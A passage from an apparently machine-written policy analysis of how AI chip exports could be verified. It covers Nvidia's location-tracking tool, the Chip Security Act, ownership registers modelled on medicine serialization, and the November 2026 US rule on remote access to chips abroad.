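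Fleet Intelligence may also be easier to fool than the method CSET favours. Nvidia's announcement doesn't explain how the tool measures location. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it combines communication delays with telemetry, which is data a server sends about itself. The tool is close to ping-based verification if the location depends on timed answers that the chip signs. But if it depends mainly on telemetry from software the owner controls, the tool is closer to an inventory tool, which CSET found not secure enough.

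Publishing the software lets customers check that it isn't spying on them, but it also lets a dishonest owner study the code and write a version that sends false reports. Signatures from the chip would prevent some of this. A report that the owner produces for an audit is weaker evidence than one the chip sends directly to an independent landmark.

Businesses that depend on export licences may accept the tool readily. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval. He was more worried that the new licensing rules would delay sales to customers who had already passed background checks.

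### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change its own conditions at any time, and they don't bind other chipmakers. The Chip Security Act would put a requirement into law. The text the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. According to the text Rehman quotes, the mechanism must, to the extent practicable, enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

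Rehman counts about four options in the bill, including pings, and any one of them would be enough. According to Newsroom America, the ping option is the toughest and would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online. CSIS noted that the version introduced in 2025 also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in the same month as the committee vote, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Foster says that in private talks, Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing.

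Other evidence makes the claim that location checks are infeasible look weak. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. He didn't expect it to be much work. Nvidia has acknowledged that it could build a system that sends "limited telemetry", including location. It is fairer to criticize the checks as untested, since software that works for cooperative customers may not work against a smuggler.

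Supporters have been trying to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee has also passed a version, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations over the act were continuing and that the final text was due in December.

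R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that using the defence bill inhibits debate on the proposal. That concern is reasonable because so much depends on the details. Shao (2026), in *Chip Wall*, criticizes the bill for vague wording and a lack of enforcement. Vague wording would let the Commerce Department adopt a better method later, but it would also let the department accept a weak one. For example, a yearly inspection on an agreed date might count as compliance, just as a weekly signed ping would.

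### Scale, security, privacy and trust

Tech Policy Press argues that tracking chips in real time is infeasible at scale because it would require vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive checks. This objection applies more strongly to continuous tracking than to an occasional check of whether a chip could be in China. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. International cooperation would still matter after a failed check, because someone would have to visit the site and BIS has few people to send.

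Nvidia has warned about backdoors and kill switches, but supporters answer that pings are not secret and do not control the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, goes further in its publication *The Chip Security Act*. It claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, although the clause it quotes is weaker than a ban.

A ping check doesn't need the power to stop a chip or read its memory, so a flaw in it should do less damage than a flaw in a remote off-switch. But it still carries some risk, which R Street's essay refers to in its subtitle, "Building an Attack Surface". An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can try to get into a system. Many operators keep their AI chips away from the open internet, and new firmware that accepts outside messages gives attackers another place to look for mistakes. Operators could reduce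 the risk by sending all messages through one guarded computer that communicates only with known landmarks.

The strength of the privacy objection depends on what the system collects. The Heritage Foundation argues that a delay check can confirm a chip's location without sending any additional data, because a security module in the chip signs the message. IAPS likewise says such methods let owners make verifiable claims about approximate location without invasive monitoring. The customer's files and the chip's calculations need not leave the building. But whoever runs the landmarks would learn when each chip was answering and roughly where it was. Records for thousands of chips could reveal how large a data centre was and when it expanded, which a company or defence ministry might want to keep secret. Telemetry could reveal considerably more, so a plain ping is better where privacy matters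 most.

Foreign buyers may object to American tracking however it works, as China did when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI.

CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite. Without location checks, it argues, the US government has to choose between broad restrictions, which push countries towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which make diversion easier. With checks, it could approve more sales. This is persuasive for a reseller like Rudometkin's, which may otherwise face a long wait for a licence, but less so for a government that already has access to American chips and would get nothing in return for being tracked. The argument also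 depends on Washington actually approving more sales, which the bill's tracking requirement doesn't by itself guarantee.

### When a chip doesn't answer

A ping can reach a chip only if the chip has power and a network connection. A chip in a crate between Taiwan and Malaysia, or on a warehouse shelf, has neither. Much diversion happens at this stage, before anyone has installed the servers. Trackers in the packaging can sometimes follow the chips until then. Some lawful data centres also keep their chips permanently offline for security, and CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits for these.

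A chip that has reached China doesn't have to respond either. Its new owner can block messages to the landmarks and still use the chip to train AI models, because training doesn't require a connection to the outside world. Only a careless owner would let a chip respond from Shenzhen, so most diverted chips would stop responding. The system's value therefore depends largely on what the exporter does when that happens.

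A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, in a repair shop, in a box of spares or behind a badly configured firewall. An item missing from a shop's stock count is ambiguous in the same way.

Suppose an exporter has sold 10,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 200 of them, all of which are silent, and 5 per cent of the other 9,800, or 490 chips, have been silent for a month for innocent reasons. Of the 690 silent chips, 29 per cent are in the wrong hands, compared with 2 per cent of all the chips sold. The exporter therefore has good reason to ask about a silent chip, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone of diverting it.

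The exporter could then give every owner two weeks to switch on the silent chips so that they can respond. If nine-tenths of the undiverted chips did so, 49 would remain silent alongside the 200 diverted ones, and about 80 per cent of the silent chips would be diverted. All these figures are invented, but they show why the second request matters. Similarly, a shop assistant looks in the stockroom before recording an item as lost.

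The pattern of missing responses would also help. A sudden gap can be innocent, since one failed network switch can cut off hundreds of chips at once, but that kind of gap usually ends when a technician fixes the switch. If 500 chips from a single order never respond, and the buyer says each month that the building is nearly ready, the exporter has good reason to send someone to check.

A missing answer means less for chips sold before the system began, because many of their owners would never install the update and the exporter would have no earlier answers for comparison. A shop's first stock count has the same weakness if nobody recorded the original stock. The exporter could fix this for new sales by having each chip answer a landmark at the factory and requiring another answer soon after delivery. The exporter would then notice a shipment that missed its deadline within weeks, while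 the sales papers were recent and the people named on them might still be reachable.

The rule would also have to cover chips in storage, or owners would routinely claim that chips that failed to respond were in storage. An inspector sent to a warehouse could connect a few stored machines to power and the internet and wait for each to respond to the nearest landmark.

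## Who holds a chip and who uses it from abroad

A location check can show that an AI chip is still in Malaysia, but not whether the company that bought it still owns it. If the owner sold its data centre to a Beijing firm, the chips would respond to pings as quickly as before. Finding out who holds a chip requires records about companies, which none of the retail devices provide. The medicine trade keeps such records because fake medicines can kill and often look just like real ones.

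### Registers of medicine packs

Since February 2019, most prescription medicines sold in the European Union have carried a tamper-evident seal and a square barcode. The barcode contains the product code, batch number, expiry date and a serial number unique to that pack. Manufacturers must randomize the serial numbers so that a forger has less than a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a valid one. Greece and Italy, which already had national systems, got six more years to comply.

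The manufacturer uploads each pack's number to a European hub, which passes it to national databases. When a pharmacist hands over the medicine, a scan confirms that the number is active and cancels it. Wholesalers have to scan packs only in riskier cases, such as when they buy from a wholesaler the manufacturer hasn't appointed. The EU system therefore covers the start and end of a pack's journey well but often doesn't show who held it in between.

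In the United States, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires a company that sells a medicine to another company to give the buyer an electronic record of the sale. Both companies must be licensed or registered to trade in medicines. There is no central database, so an investigator traces a pack by asking each owner in turn. Records for individual packs were due in November 2023, but many companies could not yet exchange accurate data, so the Food and Drug Administration delayed enforcement for a year and then granted further exemptions. The exemption for small pharmacies ran until 27 November 2026.

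A register can expose even a perfect copy of a serial number. Suppose a counterfeiter photographs one genuine pack and prints its code on 500 fakes. The first of the 501 packs to reach a pharmacist passes the check, and the database cancels the number. Each of the other 500 raises an alert when it is checked. The alert doesn't show which pack is genuine, and if a fake came first, a patient already has it. But 500 alerts for one number almost certainly mean that someone is copying the code.

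This has worked in practice. In October 2023 the European Medicines Agency warned that wholesalers in the EU and Britain had received fake pens labelled as Ozempic, a diabetes medicine. The packs carried serial numbers from genuine packs, but the numbers showed as inactive when scanned. The agency had no evidence that any legal pharmacy had given the fakes to patients.

Most alerts have ordinary causes. Some manufacturers uploaded their numbers late, and some pharmacists scanned the same pack twice. Scanners set to the wrong keyboard language swapped letters in the code, so the database didn't recognize it. Even if only one scan in 2,000 raised a false alert, a country that dispensed a billion packs a year would have 500,000 to explain. Pharmacists would soon ignore them, as shop staff ignore exit alarms, so much of the work after 2019 went into fixing data and scanners.

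EU law makes manufacturers pay for the databases, while pharmacies buy their own scanners and use staff time to handle alerts. The cost per pack has to be very low because many medicines sell for a few euros. A register of AI chips could cost $100 per chip and add only 0.2 per cent to a $50,000 price. It would also have perhaps millions of entries, rather than the billions in the medicine databases.

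Records of each sale are only as reliable as the companies that make them. In a 2022 lawsuit, the American drugmaker Gilead said distributors had sold 85,247 counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines with false papers about their origin. Pharmacies had received the documents the law required. A chip smuggler with a shell company could produce equally complete documents.

### A register of chips

In a 2023 paper for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist recommended a registry of AI chips together with a programme of end-use checks. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed an international registry, to which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Governments would then know how much computing power each company and country had. The group warned that a registry might encourage a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

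A useful register entry would need the chip's electronic identity, since anyone can copy a sticker. It would also need the owner, the owner's ultimate parent company, the data centre's operator if different, and the date of the last successful check. For a resale, the seller could name the buyer, the buyer could accept, and the chip could sign a fresh random number at its new address. The register would change the owner's name only after all three steps.

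Resale is the easy case, because both companies usually want proof of who owns the goods. Other events leave more room for dishonesty.

| Event | What the register would need | How an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Reports from both companies and an answer from the chip | Sell privately and stay on the register as the owner |
| Repair | Separate entries for the faulty chip and its replacement | Report a working chip as faulty and sell it |
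| Scrapping | Confirmation from an approved recycler that it destroyed the chip | Pay the recycler to confirm it and keep the chip |
| Takeover | The new parent company, for every chip the business owns | Sell the shares abroad and tell nobody |

Takeovers would probably cause the most trouble. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully owns 10,000 chips, and its holding company in the Cayman Islands sells 60 per cent of the shares to a firm in Shenzhen. No chips are moved or sold, but all 10,000 now belong to a company with a Chinese parent. The register would be wrong unless the owner had to report the sale, and someone would have to check its reports against company records from time to time.

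Who runs the register also matters. BIS has legal power over exporters, but it is short of staff, and foreign companies may not want to give an American agency a list of everything they own. Nvidia already knows the identities of its chips, but it makes money from selling them. The EU's medicine hub, which manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacists run together through a non-profit organisation supervised by governments, could be a model for a compromise. The equivalent for chips would have to include at least some of the countries that buy them, because those countries would otherwise have little reason to trust it.

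Copied serial numbers would be harder to catch on chips than on medicines. Counterfeiters try to sell fake medicines to honest pharmacies, which scan every pack, whereas people who divert chips take genuine goods away from those who would scan them. Allen described smugglers putting copied serial numbers on other machines before an inspection, when the real servers were already in China. The servers' new owners had no reason to report those numbers to an American register, so the inspector's scan would have been the only one and would have raised no alert.

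A duplicate would show up when both holders wanted something from the seller. A data centre in China might send a faulty chip for warranty repair through a dealer in another country while the register listed the same chip as running in Johor. Or a front company might sell its chips to a second lawful buyer but keep telling the exporter that it still had them. The exporter would discover the conflict when the second buyer tried to register the chips. Requiring registration before a repair or a software contract would catch some false entries, but not those for chips that never need official support.

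### Checking the buyer

A register of chip holders is useful only if the names in it identify who actually holds the chips. A shell company is a legally registered company with little or no business of its own. Its certificate is genuine, and its director may be a local agent who acts for dozens of other companies, so a seller who checks only that the company exists will find nothing wrong.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar looks for checks that exporters could introduce within about a year. One is a fuller version of the "know your customer" checks that banks use. Exporters would use specialized software to search company filings and other public records for links between a buyer and restricted firms. They could also compare the buyer's stated purpose with its actual line of business.

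A company that registered in Kuala Lumpur six weeks ago might try to buy 1,000 chips for $50 million. Its filings might show that it shares a director with a firm in Shenzhen, and the exporter might find no lease on a building with enough power to run the chips. Any one of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify holding the order until the buyer showed where the money came from.

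Avellar considers such checks effective for exposing hidden ownership before a sale, but not for monitoring a buyer afterwards. That limit seems right, and public records also have gaps that a well-funded smuggler can use, who could buy an old company with real accounts and employees, or pay someone with no known ties to China to hold the shares. In the Gatekeeper case, the buyer Lenovo dealt with was a Texan with an American company, and the link to Shenzhen was a private agreement that no company register would have contained.

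The legal test for ownership can matter as much as the search for the owner. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of companies that may not receive certain American goods, and for years a listed company could often avoid the restriction by buying through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the change until 9 November 2026. The half-ownership test would still not cover a firm in which a listed company held 49 per cent and appointed the management.

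The licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the parent company is headquartered and applies whether or not the parent is on a list. The requirement dates from November 2023, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. Until November 2026, it did not clearly stop an independent Singaporean firm from buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese company.

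Independent auditors could repeat the checks after delivery. Avellar notes that BIS could accredit them to make up for its staff shortage, but that no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor who returned a year later could ask to see the share register and bank statements as well as the servers. This would be expensive for a reseller with 50 chips but quite cheap for one with 50,000.

### A chip that never leaves

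Suppose a Malaysian company owns 8,000 H100s and has kept them all in the building named on its licence. The seals are intact, the chips pass their location checks, and the register lists the right owner. The company rents 2,000 of the chips to a customer in Singapore for $3 an hour each, or about $4.3 million a month. The customer is a front for an AI developer in China, whose engineers log in from Hangzhou and train a model on them.

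Using chips from abroad has no real equivalent in shop theft. When a thief takes a coat, the shop's next stock count will be one short. The Malaysian company still has all 8,000 chips and is making money from them, so counting them can't reveal the problem. The developer needs only an account and a way to pay, so it doesn't have to bribe a warehouse worker or print a label.

The owner of the chips can end remote use at any time, and the developer has to trust a foreign company with its data. But remote use avoids the smuggler's markup and the risk of seizure, and for a long time it was often legal. American rules restricted the sale of chips to Chinese companies but generally did not stop those companies from renting them abroad. A data centre could be involved in both smuggling and remote access. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China, and *U.S. tightens controls on remote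 access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that it is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access.

### The November 2026 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026; "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this had never happened with a BIS rule before.

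The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026), applies the same headquarters test to a data centre's remote customers. It requires a licence only if they will get a "significant volume" of computing power, whether directly or indirectly, so using an intermediary doesn't remove the need for a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case.

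"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 at 8-bit precision has about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, or 94 eight-chip servers. Renting 750 H100s at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.6 million a month. Meta used more than 20 times as many chips for the training run described earlier, so the rule would cover any project on that scale in a single data centre.

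A developer could try to avoid a threshold by staying just below it in several places. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked" data centres, meaning ones networked to share work and data as a single system. The developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. Training one large model across the ten sites would be slow, but each site could run copies of a finished model, which need little contact with each other.

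The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products in online shops or videos on social media, because BIS considers them a smaller threat. The exemption makes enforcement harder because a data centre that relies on it has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is. A large Chinese internet company, for example, may want to use the same chips for recommendations in the morning and for training a chatbot at night.

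A separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The exemption for American buyers also covers their foreign subsidiaries, as long as someone reports the shipments. Stan describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says the exporter must file them.

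The American exemption saves paperwork for companies such as Google, which are very unlikely to disappear with a shipment. But it treats nationality as a sign of honesty, so a smuggler could set up the front company in Delaware instead of Kuala Lumpur. The reports would at least show BIS which unfamiliar American companies had suddenly begun buying chips for Malaysia.

### What gives Washington the power

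The legal basis for a remote access rule is indirect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the movement of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time is a service, and in 2009 BIS advised companies that providing computing capacity was not in itself subject to its regulations. Supporters of tighter controls have therefore promoted the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would write the power to control remote access into law.

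The November rule avoids much of this problem by controlling shipments of chips rather than remote access to them. What the seller knows about a data centre's future customers determines whether it needs a licence to ship chips there. American regulations define "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts. A seller who had heard that a data centre was full of Chinese customers could not protect itself by not asking.

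For chips already abroad, BIS relies on its power over transfers within a foreign country, which can include a change in how the goods are used. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre owner needs a licence to start selling access above the threshold to Chinese companies, even if the owner took no part in the original export. BIS also claims authority over many chips made in Taiwan because their production depends on American technology. Building those chips into a foreign-made machine doesn't remove them from that authority, however small the American share of the machine's value.

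Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A court in Texas can't easily punish a company in Johor, but BIS can block it from getting more chips. A cloud company that can't replace its hardware will fall behind within a few years, though the threat is much weaker against a company that plans to close anyway.

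Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote access "significant but contestable". A cloud company that signed a lawful contract in 2025 might reasonably object to being told a year later that it was breaking the rules. The rule has taken effect despite these disputes, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### How companies and governments responded

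Nvidia had already begun to pressure its customers. Early in November it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Some objected that this would hurt their business. The limit is generous, since a company with $1 billion in revenue could still earn $490 million from Chinese customers. At $3 an hour per chip, that would pay for more than 18,000 chips running all year, about 25 times the threshold in the BIS rule.

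The rule seems to have affected cloud companies quickly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Some of these deals may only be waiting for licences, and companies may have cancelled others for unrelated reasons. The firm also thinks Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad.

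Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, has told data-centre operators to comply with US AI chip rules. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had clarified the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support for companies.

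Johari also said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that any data centre tenant had illegally re-exported chips. He wanted to see names and shipping manifests first, saying "We cannot simply accuse." That is a fair position for a minister, and a chip register could help. If Malaysian officials could see that a company had registered 4,000 chips and that 1,500 were now missing, they would have something to investigate under their own law. Malaysia is already investigating Megaspeed's local unit. Megaspeed denies evading American controls.

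On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was speaking mostly about where companies may export chips they make in Malaysia, whereas the BIS rule concerns chips going into data centres there. Still, his remarks suggest that Malaysia would resist a system that required it to treat Chinese investors differently.

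Singapore's government said it did not condone companies that used their association with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said officials were studying the rule and would try to preserve "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*).

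Singapore's home affairs ministry says that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Supermicro. If so, the United States is asking for tighter control while withholding evidence that Singapore's police could use. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face penalties such as import restrictions. That threat may get a government's attention, but a shipping record would let Singapore act much sooner.

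### What a cloud company can find out

Under the rule, data centres should carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. A cloud company can ask for registration papers, the names of the main owners and the source of payment. It can also see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and which internet addresses the customer's engineers connect from. Because it deals with its customers every day, it is better placed to notice a change than a chip exporter, which loses sight of its goods after the sale.

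None of this proves who benefits from the work. An engineer in Hangzhou can connect through a rented computer in Singapore, and the cloud company will see only the Singaporean address. A reseller can rent 2,000 chips and divide them among 40 customers. The cloud company could require the reseller to identify those customers, but it would depend on the reseller's honesty, just as Lenovo depended on Hsu's.

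A cloud company can often observe a customer's pattern of use from power consumption and network traffic, without reading the customer's files, and this gives some indication of what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips working in step for six weeks probably means a large training run, while load that rises each morning and falls at night suggests a service for the public. A customer who claims to run a recommender system but never shows the daily pattern should have to explain why. The company can't tell from the same measurements whether a model is for weather forecasts or weapons, or whether the engineers will hand it to another company.

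These checks also reduce honest customers' privacy somewhat. A drug company may not want its cloud provider to study when it runs its largest calculations, and some customers pay for protected computing so that the provider can't see what they run. The size threshold helps because a provider can leave small customers alone and concentrate on the few that rent hundreds of chips. If it had 3,000 customers and only 60 rented that many, two employees could examine each of the 60 in some detail every year.

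If a cloud company discovers a forbidden user, it can close the account within minutes and still have the chips, whereas an exporter that discovers a diverted server can rarely get it back. But the cloud user may already have copied the finished model to a computer in China, and closing the account won't retrieve the model.
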